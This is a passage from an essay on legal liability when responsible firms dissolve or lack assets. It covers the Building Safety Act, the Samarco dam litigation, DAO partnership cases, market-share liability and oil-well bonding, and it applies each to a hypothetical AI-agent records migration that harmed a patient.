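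Parliament gave defendants some protection. A court must dismiss a revived claim if hearing it would breach the defendant's human rights, including the right to a fair trial. Claims also stay closed if the parties had settled them or a court had finally decided them. These safeguards won't help a defendant who can get a fair trial but has lost the insurance that would have paid.

The case for reviving the claims is that leaseholders or taxpayers would otherwise pay, though neither had any say in how the firms built the walls. The firms had a chance to do the work properly. Much of the evidence also survives in the building, since a surveyor can open up a wall after 25 years and see what is behind the cladding. This is a reasonable argument for compensation but not for deterrence, because a law passed in 2022 cannot change how anyone built in 2000. Only the 15-year period for new work can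 make builders more careful.

### Companies that did nothing wrong

Charles Russell Speechlys' *LODGE* (2025) quotes the tribunal in Triathlon as calling the remediation contribution order "essentially non-fault based". Get Living had no part in designing the Olympic blocks, and some of the companies in the Vista Tower case may never have had anything to do with the tower. If a company has to pay for a sister company's building, the cost may fall on its own lenders and minority shareholders, who dealt with it on the understanding that its debts were separate from the sister company's.

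This objection is weak when the parent set up the company and took the profit, because the parent chose how much money to leave in the company and gained from leaving little. A later buyer such as Get Living is a harder case, but a buyer can inspect the buildings and negotiate a lower price. In 2018, a year after Grenfell, buyers had an obvious reason to ask about cladding, though nobody could have known that Parliament would make owners liable for it.

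The objection is strongest for a company whose only link is a shared director. Its liability depends mostly on the tribunal's discretion, and the results are hard to predict. The Vista Tower companies could not avoid liability by showing that they had neither taken part nor profited, whereas in the Urban Splash case the tribunal gave heavy weight to a lack of connection with the buildings and to the interests of outside investors. A lender pricing a loan to one company in a group would want a clearer rule.

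### Arranging a group to stay outside the definition

It is mostly too late for a property group to avoid remediation contribution orders by ensuring that its project companies have no associates. The tests for shared directors and control cover the period up to 14 February 2022, more than two months before the Act became law, so selling a subsidiary or replacing a director now makes no difference. The orders also mainly concern buildings from before June 2022.

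For new buildings, the Act's wording leaves groups some room to avoid a building liability order. Suppose three unconnected companies each own a third of a vehicle, with equal rights to its votes, income and assets. None holds half, so none is associated with the vehicle unless it can in practice have the vehicle run as it wishes. If two companies each owned half, both would be associated. The judges in the Urban Splash case read the same "wishes" test as requiring "practical command rather than influence", which would make it hard to use against a one-third owner.

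Ownership by an individual leaves a larger gap. A court can make a building liability order only against a company, and a common owner makes two companies associated only if that owner is also a company. If one person directly owns both a single-project company and a profitable sister company, the two are not associated unless one controls the other. The shared-director test would often cover the sister company, but it applies only to remediation contribution orders.

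A group can also let its companies remain associated but keep few assets in them. Click Group Holdings may have been such a company, though its lack of assets may have had another cause. Joint and several liability makes this strategy harder for a large group, because claimants can pursue any associated company that has money. But the Act doesn't require any of these companies to hold assets or buy insurance against a future order.

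The government introduced another bill in October 2026. Lawyers expect it to make repair costs easier to recover from other parties, according to Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist*.

### The clinic example

Suppose a law like the Building Safety Act covered companies that handle medical records. The dissolution of the company that moved the clinic's records would not prevent an order, and three years is well within a 15-year limitation period. If a large software group had owned the company, the patient could claim the full $2 million from the group, although only $50,000 had passed to it. If the owner were a private person with no other business, the order would fail because there would be no associated company to name. The definition used for building liability orders would also exclude other companies owned by the same person. The two AI developers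 would not be associates either, since supplying a model gives them no control over the company that uses it. Even if there were a rich parent company to pursue, the patient would have to prove that the dissolved company was liable. Like a defect behind cladding, the missing allergy field can still be found, but the logs that could show how the company instructed and checked its agents are gone.

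## Several firms behind one harm: the Samarco dam and cases of unknown source

Under the Building Safety Act, a company that owns half of a project vehicle counts as its associate and may have to pay for the vehicle's defective buildings. Few other industries have such a statute, so victims must usually persuade a court that the general law makes an owner liable. The largest recent attempt concerns Samarco, a Brazilian iron ore company that the mining groups Vale and BHP own equally.

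### The Fundão dam

Samarco kept its tailings, the wet waste from processing ore, behind the Fundão dam in south-eastern Brazil. The dam collapsed on 5 November 2015. More than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied waste killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and ran more than 600 kilometres down the Doce River to the Atlantic (O'Farrell, 2025, *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*).

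Over 600,000 people, businesses and municipalities sued BHP in London, where one of its two parent companies was listed. BHP held its shares in Samarco through a Brazilian subsidiary, so the claimants had to show that liability extended beyond Samarco and the subsidiary to the parents. Both sides agreed that Brazilian law governed liability. In November 2025 Mrs Justice O'Farrell of the High Court found BHP liable on two grounds.

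The first was strict liability, which Brazil's environmental law imposes on "polluters", a term Brazilian courts also apply to people who pollute indirectly. According to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*, those courts consider who controlled, took part in, funded and profited from the activity, and who created the risk. O'Farrell (2026) notes in *Município de Mariana v BHP* that experts on both sides agreed that a controlling shareholder's use of its power does not by itself create liability. The judge therefore examined what BHP had done. She found that BHP and Vale were Samarco's "directing mind" and had taken charge of assessing and managing its risks. BHP had also approved and funded the projects that raised production and the height of the dam, which led to the collapse. The claimants did not have to pursue Samarco first.

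The second ground was fault. BHP had taken responsibility for managing the dam's risks, so it had a duty to manage them with care. The judge held that BHP knew or should have known about the inadequate drainage and other structural problems.

The claimants also argued that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder. This third claim failed because the judge held that, under Brazil's company law, only the controlled company can sue for a breach of a controlling shareholder's duties. The court held BHP liable for its own part in the venture, so it did not need to pierce Samarco's corporate veil.

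This reasoning may seem to punish owners for getting involved in safety. If BHP had left the dam entirely to Samarco's managers, the fault claim would have been much weaker. Brazilian environmental law partly answers this objection because owners can also be liable for funding a project and profiting from it, and a passive owner usually does both. English law gives owners more reason to stay uninvolved. Linklaters points to two UK Supreme Court decisions, Vedanta v Lungowe (2019) and Okpabi v Shell (2021), under which a parent company's duty to its subsidiary's victims depends largely on how far the parent intervened in running the operation.

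### Settlements, appeals and damages

*BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling* reports that Brazil signed a 170-billion-real ($34.6 billion) agreement with BHP, Vale and Samarco in the first week of the London trial. BHP's *UK Group Action* reports that a programme under the agreement made more than 303,000 payments between February 2025 and March 2026, totalling 11.2 billion reais, or about 37,000 reais each on average. Many recipients signed away further claims. It also reports that the English court upheld releases signed by people who had received full compensation in Brazil, and that BHP expects this to cut the number of claimants in London from about 620,000 to 340,000.

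In May 2026, the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal the liability ruling. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, so BHP had to show that the judge's reading of Brazilian law was "plainly wrong", and the court held that it was "a world away" from doing so. Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026) objects that defendants in such cases have almost no right of appeal, which is a fair complaint when the sums are this large.

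No claimant in London has received damages yet. The next trial, on which kinds of loss count and how to measure them, should run from April 2027 to March 2028, and each claimant must then prove an individual loss. The claimants are also divided over who represents them. *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal* (Rose, 2026) reports that a committee of clients tried to change law firms and is appealing a High Court ruling that it had no power to do so.

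BHP and Vale agreed in July 2024 to each pay half of anything due to claimants in the English action and a separate Dutch one, according to a BHP filing to investors. Such an agreement doesn't limit what a victim can collect from either company.

The owners have fared better in criminal law. Fonseca (2026), in *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse*, reports that a Brazilian appeals court convicted Samarco and three former managers, while BHP and Vale remain acquitted. The criminal case still helped the civil claimants. They normally had five years to sue, but O'Farrell held that under Brazil's civil code the criminal investigation had postponed the start of that period until at least 2024.

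### Ventures without a company

If BHP and Vale had run the mine together directly instead of through a company, the claimants might have had a much shorter trial. In most American states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Britain's Partnership Act of 1890 has a similar test. Partners are jointly and severally liable for harm the business causes, and one who pays the whole loss must try to recover a share from the others. In many American states, the victim must first try to collect from the partnership's assets.

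A joint venture that is not set up as a company usually fits this description if its members share both profits and control. Oil companies that drill together routinely state in their contracts that they are not partners and that each is liable only for its own share. That clause governs relations among the members, but a court hearing an outsider's claim also looks at how the members ran the business.

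Partners are liable for what their business does because they are partners, so claimants suing a partnership avoid the hardest step in the Samarco case. The claimants there needed months of evidence about committees, audits and budgets to show that BHP was involved enough to be liable, and their lawyers put the cost of that stage at £189 million. Partners remain liable after the partnership ends for what the business did while they belonged to it.

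### Organisations run by software

American courts have applied the partnership rule to decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that manages a project by voting with digital tokens, and programs on a blockchain carry out the transactions. Many DAOs never registered as a company, and some of their founders believed this left regulators and claimants with nobody to sue.

The founders of bZx, a service for borrowing and trading cryptocurrency, ran it through a limited liability company until August 2021, when they handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) that later took the name Ooki. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, sued the DAO for offering trading without a licence. The agency delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post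 in its online forum. A federal court in California accepted this method and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down the website.

That penalty applied to the DAO, but the Commission also held the two founders personally liable as members, in a $250,000 settlement. It counted anyone who had voted with tokens as a member. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing in part that such a rule discourages people from voting, even for better safeguards. Her objection resembles the one about BHP and safety.

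A private claim went further in principle. In November 2021 a hacker tricked a bZx developer into opening a malicious email attachment, got the keys to the system and stole about $55 million. Users who lost about $1.7 million sued the DAO, its founders and investors who held its tokens. In Sarcuni v. bZx DAO (2023), another federal court in California held that the users had alleged enough to treat the token holders as partners, since the holders governed the business and could share its profits. If the users proved this, any one token holder could owe the whole loss.

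The Sarcuni decision only allowed the case to continue, and later rulings have set limits. In Samuels v. Lido DAO (2024), a court let a similar claim proceed against three investment firms but dismissed the claim against a fourth because the complaint did not show that it had helped govern the DAO. Members can also protect themselves by registering their DAO as a limited liability company, which Wyoming has allowed since 2021. But the cases establish that a business still has owners when it is automated, and that people who don't choose a legal form for it may face unlimited liability.

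### When nobody can show who did it

Partners chose to run one business, so it seems fair that each should answer for the others, but firms that separately did the same harmful thing made no such choice. Normally a victim must prove that a particular defendant probably caused the injury. If two unconnected firms are equally likely to have done it, the chance for each is 50 percent, just short of what the victim must prove, so neither is liable.

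California's Supreme Court made an exception in Summers v. Tice (1948). Two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Since he could not show whose gun it came from, the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole loss. The exception was easy to justify because both men had been careless and the one who fired the pellet was certainly one of the defendants.

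Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women from the 1940s to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer ten or more years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and by then few families could find out which one had supplied the mother. The California Supreme Court held that a daughter could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each maker would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

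Suppose company A sold 50 percent of the drug, B sold 30 percent and C, now dissolved, sold 20 percent. A daughter with a $1 million loss collects $500,000 from A and $300,000 from B. She cannot recover the remaining $200,000, because the same court held in 1988 that the surviving companies need not cover an absent company's share. Since only one company made her mother's pills, this division is wrong in almost every individual case, but it is roughly right over many cases. If 1,000 daughters each lose $1 million, A probably caused about 500 of the injuries and pays $500 million in all.

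The calculation works only if every company's product was equally dangerous. DES tablets were chemically the same, but asbestos products vary in how readily they release fibres, and most American courts have refused to apply market-share liability to them. Many states reject the doctrine altogether.

English courts relaxed the proof of causation for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), several employers in turn had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and medical experts could not tell whose fibres had started the cancer. Under the ordinary test, these workers would have lost, even though a worker with only one careless employer would have won. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk.

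In Fairchild, the Lords did not decide how much each employer should pay. In Barker v Corus (2006), they decided that each owed only a share in proportion to the risk it had created. Because many of the employers were insolvent and their insurers untraceable, victims would have lost part of their compensation, just as the daughter lost C's 20 percent. Within three months, Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma. It made every liable employer responsible for the whole loss and allowed each to claim contributions from the others.

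The proportionate rule still applies to other diseases. In Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks (2016), six employers accounted for 35.2 percent of the asbestos exposure of a man who died of lung cancer. His family recovered £61,600 of their £175,000 loss.

English courts have also kept the exception narrow. In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen and the baby became almost blind, but four other conditions common in premature babies could have had the same effect. The Lords held that adding excess oxygen to several unrelated possible causes did not prove that the oxygen was responsible. They left that decision in place in Fairchild.

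### Agents from several companies

A victim of one company's agents often doesn't need any of these exceptions. In Cassidy v Ministry of Health (1951), a man went into hospital with two stiff fingers and left with four stiff fingers. He could not say whether the surgeon, another doctor or a nurse had been careless, but the hospital was responsible for all of them, so he won without identifying who was at fault. A deployer running 12 subagents is much like the hospital, provided that courts attribute an agent's mistakes to its deployer as they do an employee's mistakes to an employer. Gabison and Xian note that this kind of liability depends on control and normally doesn't extend to independent contractors.

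In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a "problem of many hands" makes accountability hard to track in large systems of agents. They imagine an orchestrator producing a financial report. One agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and the orchestrator combines the results. If each belongs to a different company, any of those companies could be the source of a wrong figure in the report.

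In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that liability rules assume one agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it, and gives three examples:

- Product law has rules for makers of components, but they assume that somebody chose the parts in advance. An orchestrator chooses other agents while it works, so it is unclear whether its developer counts as the assembler of a finished product.
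- An employer's liability depends on having authorised the worker. Where agents hire agents across company boundaries, no human chose the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but without a record of what passed between the agents, they have no basis for dividing the fault.

The second example is the weakest. An employer can be liable for an employee's act without having approved it, and a deployer that lets an orchestrator pick other agents has authorised it to do so. If the deployer set no limits on which agents the orchestrator could use, that may itself be negligent. The third example confuses whether each defendant is liable to the victim with how the defendants should divide the loss. When two careless acts combine to cause a single injury, common law courts have long treated each as a cause and let the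 victim recover full damages from either wrongdoer. The records then matter mainly for dividing the loss between the defendants.

Courts have even held defendants liable without knowing which of them was careless. In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses did not all work for the same employer. California's Supreme Court required everyone who had been in charge of the unconscious patient to explain what had happened. At the retrial they all said they had seen nothing unusual, and the judge held every one of them liable. Companies whose agents worked on a victim's data are in a similar position if they alone hold the logs. But other courts have rarely followed Ybarra far beyond the operating room, and its reasoning doesn't fit a developer that only supplied a model and never saw the data.

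Srinivasan's argument is much stronger when most of the agents worked properly. Both hunters fired carelessly, every DES maker sold the same harmful drug, and each Fairchild employer broke its duty to the workers. But if one agent out of ten makes a mistake, the companies behind the other nine may have done nothing wrong, and neither Sindell nor Fairchild gives a court a reason to hold them liable.

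A claimant could get around this by proving that all the models had the same defect, such as a tendency to drop fields from long records. Market share would then be a poor measure, because models differ in how often they fail. Suppose model A processed 6,000 records and drops a field from 1 in every 1,000, while model B processed 4,000 and drops a field from 6 in every 1,000. A would be expected to make 6 errors and B 24. If a court divided a $1 million loss by the amount of work, A's developer would pay $600,000. If it divided the loss by risk, as in Barker, A's developer would pay $200,000 and B's $800,000.

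If the developers have kept the same versions of both models, an expert with the original instructions could run them thousands of times on similar records and estimate each model's error rate. An 80 percent chance that B made the mistake might seem to meet the ordinary standard of proof, but courts are reluctant to find a defendant liable on statistics alone.

Sometimes no agent is at fault. One agent might write 4 March as 03/04, in the American order, and another might read it as 3 April. Each follows a common convention, and the mistake is connecting them without agreeing on a format. A court would look at who built or configured the connection, much as O'Farrell looked at who had controlled and funded the dam. That is usually the orchestrator's deployer or developer rather than the supplier of a model. Selling access to a model does not make the seller a partner in the buyer's business,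 but two firms that run an agent service together and share its profits could be partners even if they never discussed forming a partnership.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another, and a verified identity linking each agent to its developer. Srinivasan also wants legislators to decide how to allocate liability. The post's options are joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible.

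For harm that appears late, the choice among these options matters at least as much as the logs, which someone may have deleted by then. Under proportionate liability, the victim bears the share of any company that has dissolved. Joint and several liability shifts that loss to the remaining companies. A large firm may then have to pay for a small one's carelessness, but unlike the victim, it can protect itself beforehand by refusing to let its agents work with uninsured strangers or by settling the shares by contract, as BHP and Vale did. The case for making one company pay everything is still much weaker if nobody has shown that its agent, or its way of using agents, was at fault.

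### The clinic example

The patient could sue the company that moved the clinic's records without identifying which of its twelve subagents dropped the allergy field, because all twelve worked for it. But the company has no money, and the two developers were its suppliers, not its partners. Suppose nine subagents used the first developer's model and three used the second's. Under market-share liability, the first developer would owe $1.5 million and the second $500,000, while the mesothelioma rule would let the patient collect the full $2 million from either. Both rules require proof that each model was defective, so the claim would fail if either model was sound. The Samarco judgment suggests suing the company's owner instead. An owner who personally set up the agents and decided what to check might be liable for their own carelessness, beyond the $50,000 limit that protects them as a shareholder.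 The patient would need evidence of those decisions, and the owner may not have $2 million. If two firms had run the migration as partners without forming a company, either would still owe the whole sum.

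## Oil wells whose operators have gone: does money posted in advance change conduct?

The claimants in the Samarco case had to look for a solvent owner after the dam collapsed. Oil and gas regulators try to avoid that search by requiring each operator to post money before drilling. Oil wells are a useful test of whether posting money in advance changes conduct, because a well's last big expense comes when it has stopped earning and its operator may be about to close.

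### How wells reach operators that cannot plug them

At the end of a well's life the operator must plug it, mostly by filling the hole with cement so that oil, gas and brine cannot leak into groundwater or the air. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. By then the well brings in little or nothing, so the money has to come from savings or from other wells. An operator can put off the expense by leaving the well inactive, and can reasonably justify the delay because a rise in the oil price could make the well profitable again.

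An operator can also sell the well. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* quotes a description of how this usually happens. A company with plenty of capital drills the well and later sells it to a mid-sized operator. After three or four sales, it belongs to "some little, small guy who doesn't have the money to plug wells".

Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and the lowest-earning wells changed hands most often, usually going to a smaller firm. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar unsold wells. The gap was widest for wells that one small firm sold to another, which were about 13 percentage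 points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with a large firm.

Sellers may have an innocent reason for selling to small firms, since a small firm with low overheads can make money from a well that a large firm would close. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. The low plugging rate is what one would expect if many sellers wanted to escape the cost of plugging, but it doesn't prove that they did.

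### Who pays after a bankruptcy

A well becomes an orphan when it has no "responsible and solvent operator", as an executive says in Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025). The state then usually pays to plug it. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas has more than 10,000 orphan wells and another 147,000 inactive wells that still have a known owner.

Inside Climate News describes a typical case from Midland, Texas. In 2007 the city complained that Heritage Standard, a small oil company, had polluted its groundwater. The state regulator ordered a cleanup, but the company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The state took over six of its wells and the cleanup, which is still going on.

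When an operator goes bankrupt, whether any money is left to plug its wells depends partly on who is paid first. Canada's Supreme Court decided this question in Orphan Well Association v Grant Thornton (2019), usually known as Redwater. Redwater Energy, a small producer in Alberta, owed its bank about C$5.1 million when it failed in 2015. It held licences for 127 wells, pipelines and other facilities. The receiver took charge of 20 valuable ones, planning to sell them for the bank's benefit, and gave up the rest. Alberta's energy regulator ordered the receiver to plug the wells it had given up.

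The court held, by five votes to two, that Redwater's assets had to pay for plugging the wells before any creditor received money. Chief Justice Wagner reasoned that the regulator was not a creditor, because it was enforcing a public duty and stood to gain nothing for itself. The dissenting judges thought this gave the regulator priority over Redwater's other assets, when Parliament had deliberately limited that priority to the polluted land.

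Redwater gives banks a reason to ask about old wells before they lend, but it cannot create money that an operator doesn't have. Texas already has a claim on an insolvent producer's assets that ranks ahead of those of secured lenders, and an analyst quoted in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms* says American regulators may be "first in line when there is nothing there". A priority rule may also hasten a collapse, because lenders who expect to be repaid last have less reason to keep a weak company alive. Trident Exploration, a Canadian gas producer that shut down three months after the ruling and left thousands of wells, said Redwater had made its financial trouble worse.

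### The judgment-proof problem

An operator that expects to be insolvent when the bill is due also has less reason to be careful beforehand. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this effect, and most later work builds on that model.

A firm chooses an amount of care, x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, and an accident causes a loss of h. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)h, and the best amount of care makes this sum as small as possible. But a firm with assets of y can never pay more than y. If it is strictly liable, it therefore chooses the care that minimises

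x + p(x) × min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the loss. A firm with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000.

Suppose a job has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss. Checks costing $20,000 would reduce that chance to 5 percent. The job earns $40,000 before subtracting the cost of the checks or any loss, and the owners withdraw the $40,000 at once.

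| | Firm with $1 million | Firm with $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from the checks | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Does it pay $20,000 for them? | Yes | No |
| Cost of the job to the firm, including expected liability | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Does it take the job? | No | Yes |

The poorer firm skips worthwhile checks. It also takes a job that nobody should do, since a gain of $40,000 comes with an expected loss of $100,000. Forcing the firm to make the checks would not stop it from taking the job.

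Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a careful firm then owes nothing. In the example, the firm with $300,000 could avoid an expected liability of $30,000 by spending $20,000 on the checks, so it would make them, though it would still take the job. The rule only helps if a court can tell afterwards whether the firm was careful, which is often difficult when the harm appears years later and the records are gone.

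A bond is meant to raise y. The operator can deposit cash, which it gets back once it has plugged the well. More often it buys a surety bond, in which a surety (usually an insurer) charges a yearly fee and promises to pay the regulator if the operator doesn't plug. If the surety has to pay, it can demand the money back from the operator. An operator that deposits cash can lose its deposit, but one that buys a surety bond and then goes bankrupt loses little more than the fees. The pressure on it comes mainly from the surety, which can charge a careless operator more or refuse to cover it.

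### What the Texas bonding rule changed

Until 2002, many Texas operators could drill without a full bond. A June 2001 law required all operators to have some form of financial security from March 2002. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this change to measure how much operators had been relying on bankruptcy.

The study covers 10,489 operators. Each had to comply with the rule when it next renewed its yearly licence, and the regulator had assigned the renewal months long before. This helps the study because similar firms came under the rule at different times over 12 months and could not choose when. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* also compares Texas with Louisiana, in case something else was affecting the whole industry.

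The share of operators leaving the industry rose from 9.2 percent in the year before the rule to 14.9 percent in the year it took effect. Among the smallest fifth, most of which earned less than $27,000 a year, it rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent, while among the largest fifth it barely changed. The overall rate fell to 5.5 percent the following year, which suggests that some of the firms that left would soon have left anyway. Small firms that stayed produced about 5 percent less. They also transferred many of their leases to other operators, and most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

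Before the rule, firms leaving the industry orphaned a combined total of about 16 wells a month, which fell to about 3 afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly 23 percent. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as the comparison.

The evidence is stronger for exits than for pollution. The staggered renewal dates show clearly that the rule pushed firms out. The blowout figures only compare state totals before and after the rule, because half of the blowout records lacked a code linking them to an operator, so nobody can check whether the small firms were responsible for the improvement. The list of orphan wells dates from 2014 and leaves out those the state had already plugged. That omission would distort the result only if the state had favoured plugging wells from just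 before or just after the change, and Boomhower saw no reason to think so.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the money. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based the price of cover on an operator's finances and safety record, and that the drillers with the worst records left the market. Requiring every operator to pass an inspection by a sceptical outsider might have had much of the same effect. Violations began to fall soon after the law passed, months before anyone had to post a bond, which is consistent with operators improving their records for the insurers.

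The rule didn't solve the problem, since Texas still has thousands of orphaned wells. One reason is that the bonds are small. An operator could cover ten wells with a $25,000 bond, while plugging them might cost $400,000, so walking away was still cheaper. Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that bonds covered only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015.

Economists also disagree about how much harm orphan wells do. Boomhower's rough estimate is $119,900 per well, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater, valued partly by asking households what they would pay to avoid it. Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, examined completed cleanups in six states and found costs of about $145 million against benefits of $30 to $40 million. Their data are thin, and they think plugging the worst wells would easily be worth the money. If they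 are right, a bond large enough to make operators plug every well would sometimes cost more than the damage it prevented.

### Parent companies after Bestfoods

A rule that reduces what an owner can lose should have the opposite effect from a bond. The US Supreme Court's decision in United States v. Bestfoods (1998) made it possible to test this. Under the federal Superfund law, whoever operates a polluted site must pay to clean it up. Some appeal courts had made a parent company pay because it controlled the subsidiary that ran the site. The Supreme Court held that the parent was liable only if a court could pierce the corporate veil or if the parent had itself run the site, much as BHP later became liable for its own part in managing the dam.

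The ruling changed the law only in parts of the country where courts had been stricter with parent companies. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, could therefore compare plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at the plants of newly protected parents. Production did not change noticeably, so higher output does not explain the rise. The plants had invested less in reducing pollution, and Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a review of the paper by another economist, puts the drop in these efforts at 15 to 17 percent. According to Akey and Appel, the rise in emissions came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts.

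Plants report their own emissions to the government, so part of the increase could reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution. The estimate has also shrunk from the 10 percent that Akey and Appel reported in a 2018 draft. Still, a modest effect is believable, because the ruling removed only one of the reasons most subsidiaries had to control pollution and left others, including regulation, in place.

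### Moving dangerous work into small firms

Neither study shows whether companies set up small firms to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tried to find out by studying work that exposes people to substances that make them ill many years later. A large company that does such work itself may face huge claims, but it can hand the dangerous step to a small contractor that will have closed by the time anyone sues.

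American courts made it easier to win these liability cases in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small corporations multiplied fastest in the most hazardous industries, as would be expected if companies were moving hazardous work into them to avoid liability. They estimated that this motive increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

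That estimate deserves more caution than the other two. It is based on differences between industries, and hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, such as a general move towards contracting out. We also can't tell from a count of corporations why their founders chose that form or whether they were less careful. But this is the only one of the three studies about latent harm to people, and any company using AI agents could respond in the way it describes.

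### Small firms that cannot get a bond

The usual objection to bonds is that they shut out small firms that would do the work well. Shavell's own theory supports this objection. Suppose a chemical plant has an expected accident cost of $100,000, though a very unlikely accident could cost several million. A firm that could pay $100,000 ought to be allowed to operate, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude it. Shavell's later model, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), showed that the best asset requirement is always below the full possible loss. Shavell thought exclusion was a smaller problem for businesses than for individuals, because a business can borrow against its expected profit.

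Some operators cannot buy a surety bond at any price. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) reports that M&K Oil, a small producer, tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond and had to deposit the full amount in cash instead. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025), Emerick questioned whether the surety market could supply the larger bonds that campaigners wanted in New Mexico, and complained that the campaigners' experts relied on a theoretical model.

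The federal government raised the bonds it requires from oil operators and has since proposed lowering them. Before the increase, bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well, while cleanup cost about $71,000, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). The Biden administration raised the minimum bond covering all of an operator's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. In June 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would return the minimum to $25,000 to encourage drilling, subject to public comment, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*.

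The Texas evidence partly answers the objection, since the small firms that left included many of the worst offenders. Boomhower also argues that some of the oil production that no larger firm took over had cost society more than it was worth. The study cannot show how many careful small operators left with the careless ones. A surety has little information about a new firm, so a rule like this probably treats newcomers more harshly than they deserve.

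### How far this carries over to AI agents

These studies concern drillers, factories and other industrial firms, but the basic incentive should also apply to companies that deploy AI agents. It may well be stronger for them, because an oil company needs land, equipment and a licence, while someone can set up a company for a few hundred dollars, rent access to a model and take on work that affects thousands of people.

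Bonds would be harder to run for AI agents, though. Texas enforced its rule through a licence that every driller had to renew. Most businesses that deploy agents need no licence, so nobody could withhold one from a business that hadn't posted a bond. A regulator also knows roughly what a well will cost to plug, but the possible loss from an agent depends on what data and systems it can reach. The same agent could misfile a restaurant's invoices or a hospital's prescriptions, so a single fixed sum would be too high for the restaurant's contractor and far too low for the hospital's.

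The hardest question is when to return the bond. An inspector can confirm that a well has been plugged, but most agent tasks have no clear point at which to make a similar check. If the regulator returns the bond when the task ends, the bond won't cover harm that appears later. Holding it for ten years would tie up a small company's capital long after the work is done. For some tasks, it would be better to release the money after an independent check of the result, which would give the deployer a reason to keep its logs and make errors easy to find.

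Shavell points out that these requirements can do more harm than good when only a firm's own customers are at risk, because customers can choose a safer supplier or pay less. Many users of AI agents are in that position. The case for a bond is much stronger when the likely victims never chose the company and cannot judge it.

### The clinic example

The company that moved the clinic's records had only $50,000 to lose. Suppose that comparing the old and new records would have cost $5,000 and cut the chance of a $2 million injury from 5 to 1 percent. The check would have been worth $80,000 to the patients but at most $2,000 to the company. A cash bond of $200,000 would have raised the company's own saving to at least $8,000, more than the cost of the check. But the company didn't have $200,000, and a surety might have refused to back a new firm with a single contract. If the regulator had returned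 the bond when the company dissolved, the patient would have had nothing to collect two years later. If the regulator had kept it, the patient could have collected a tenth of the loss after proving that the company was liable. The patient would have gained most from a rule that released the money only after someone had checked the records, because the check would probably have revealed the 300 empty allergy fields.

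## Compulsory insurance: oil tankers and AI agents

A company can post a bond only if it has the money or can persuade a surety to back it. Liability insurance can cover much larger sums, because many firms pay premiums and few of them cause a serious accident in any one year. Since the 1970s, international treaties have required liability insurance for oil tankers, whose owners may have no money left to pay claims after a disaster.

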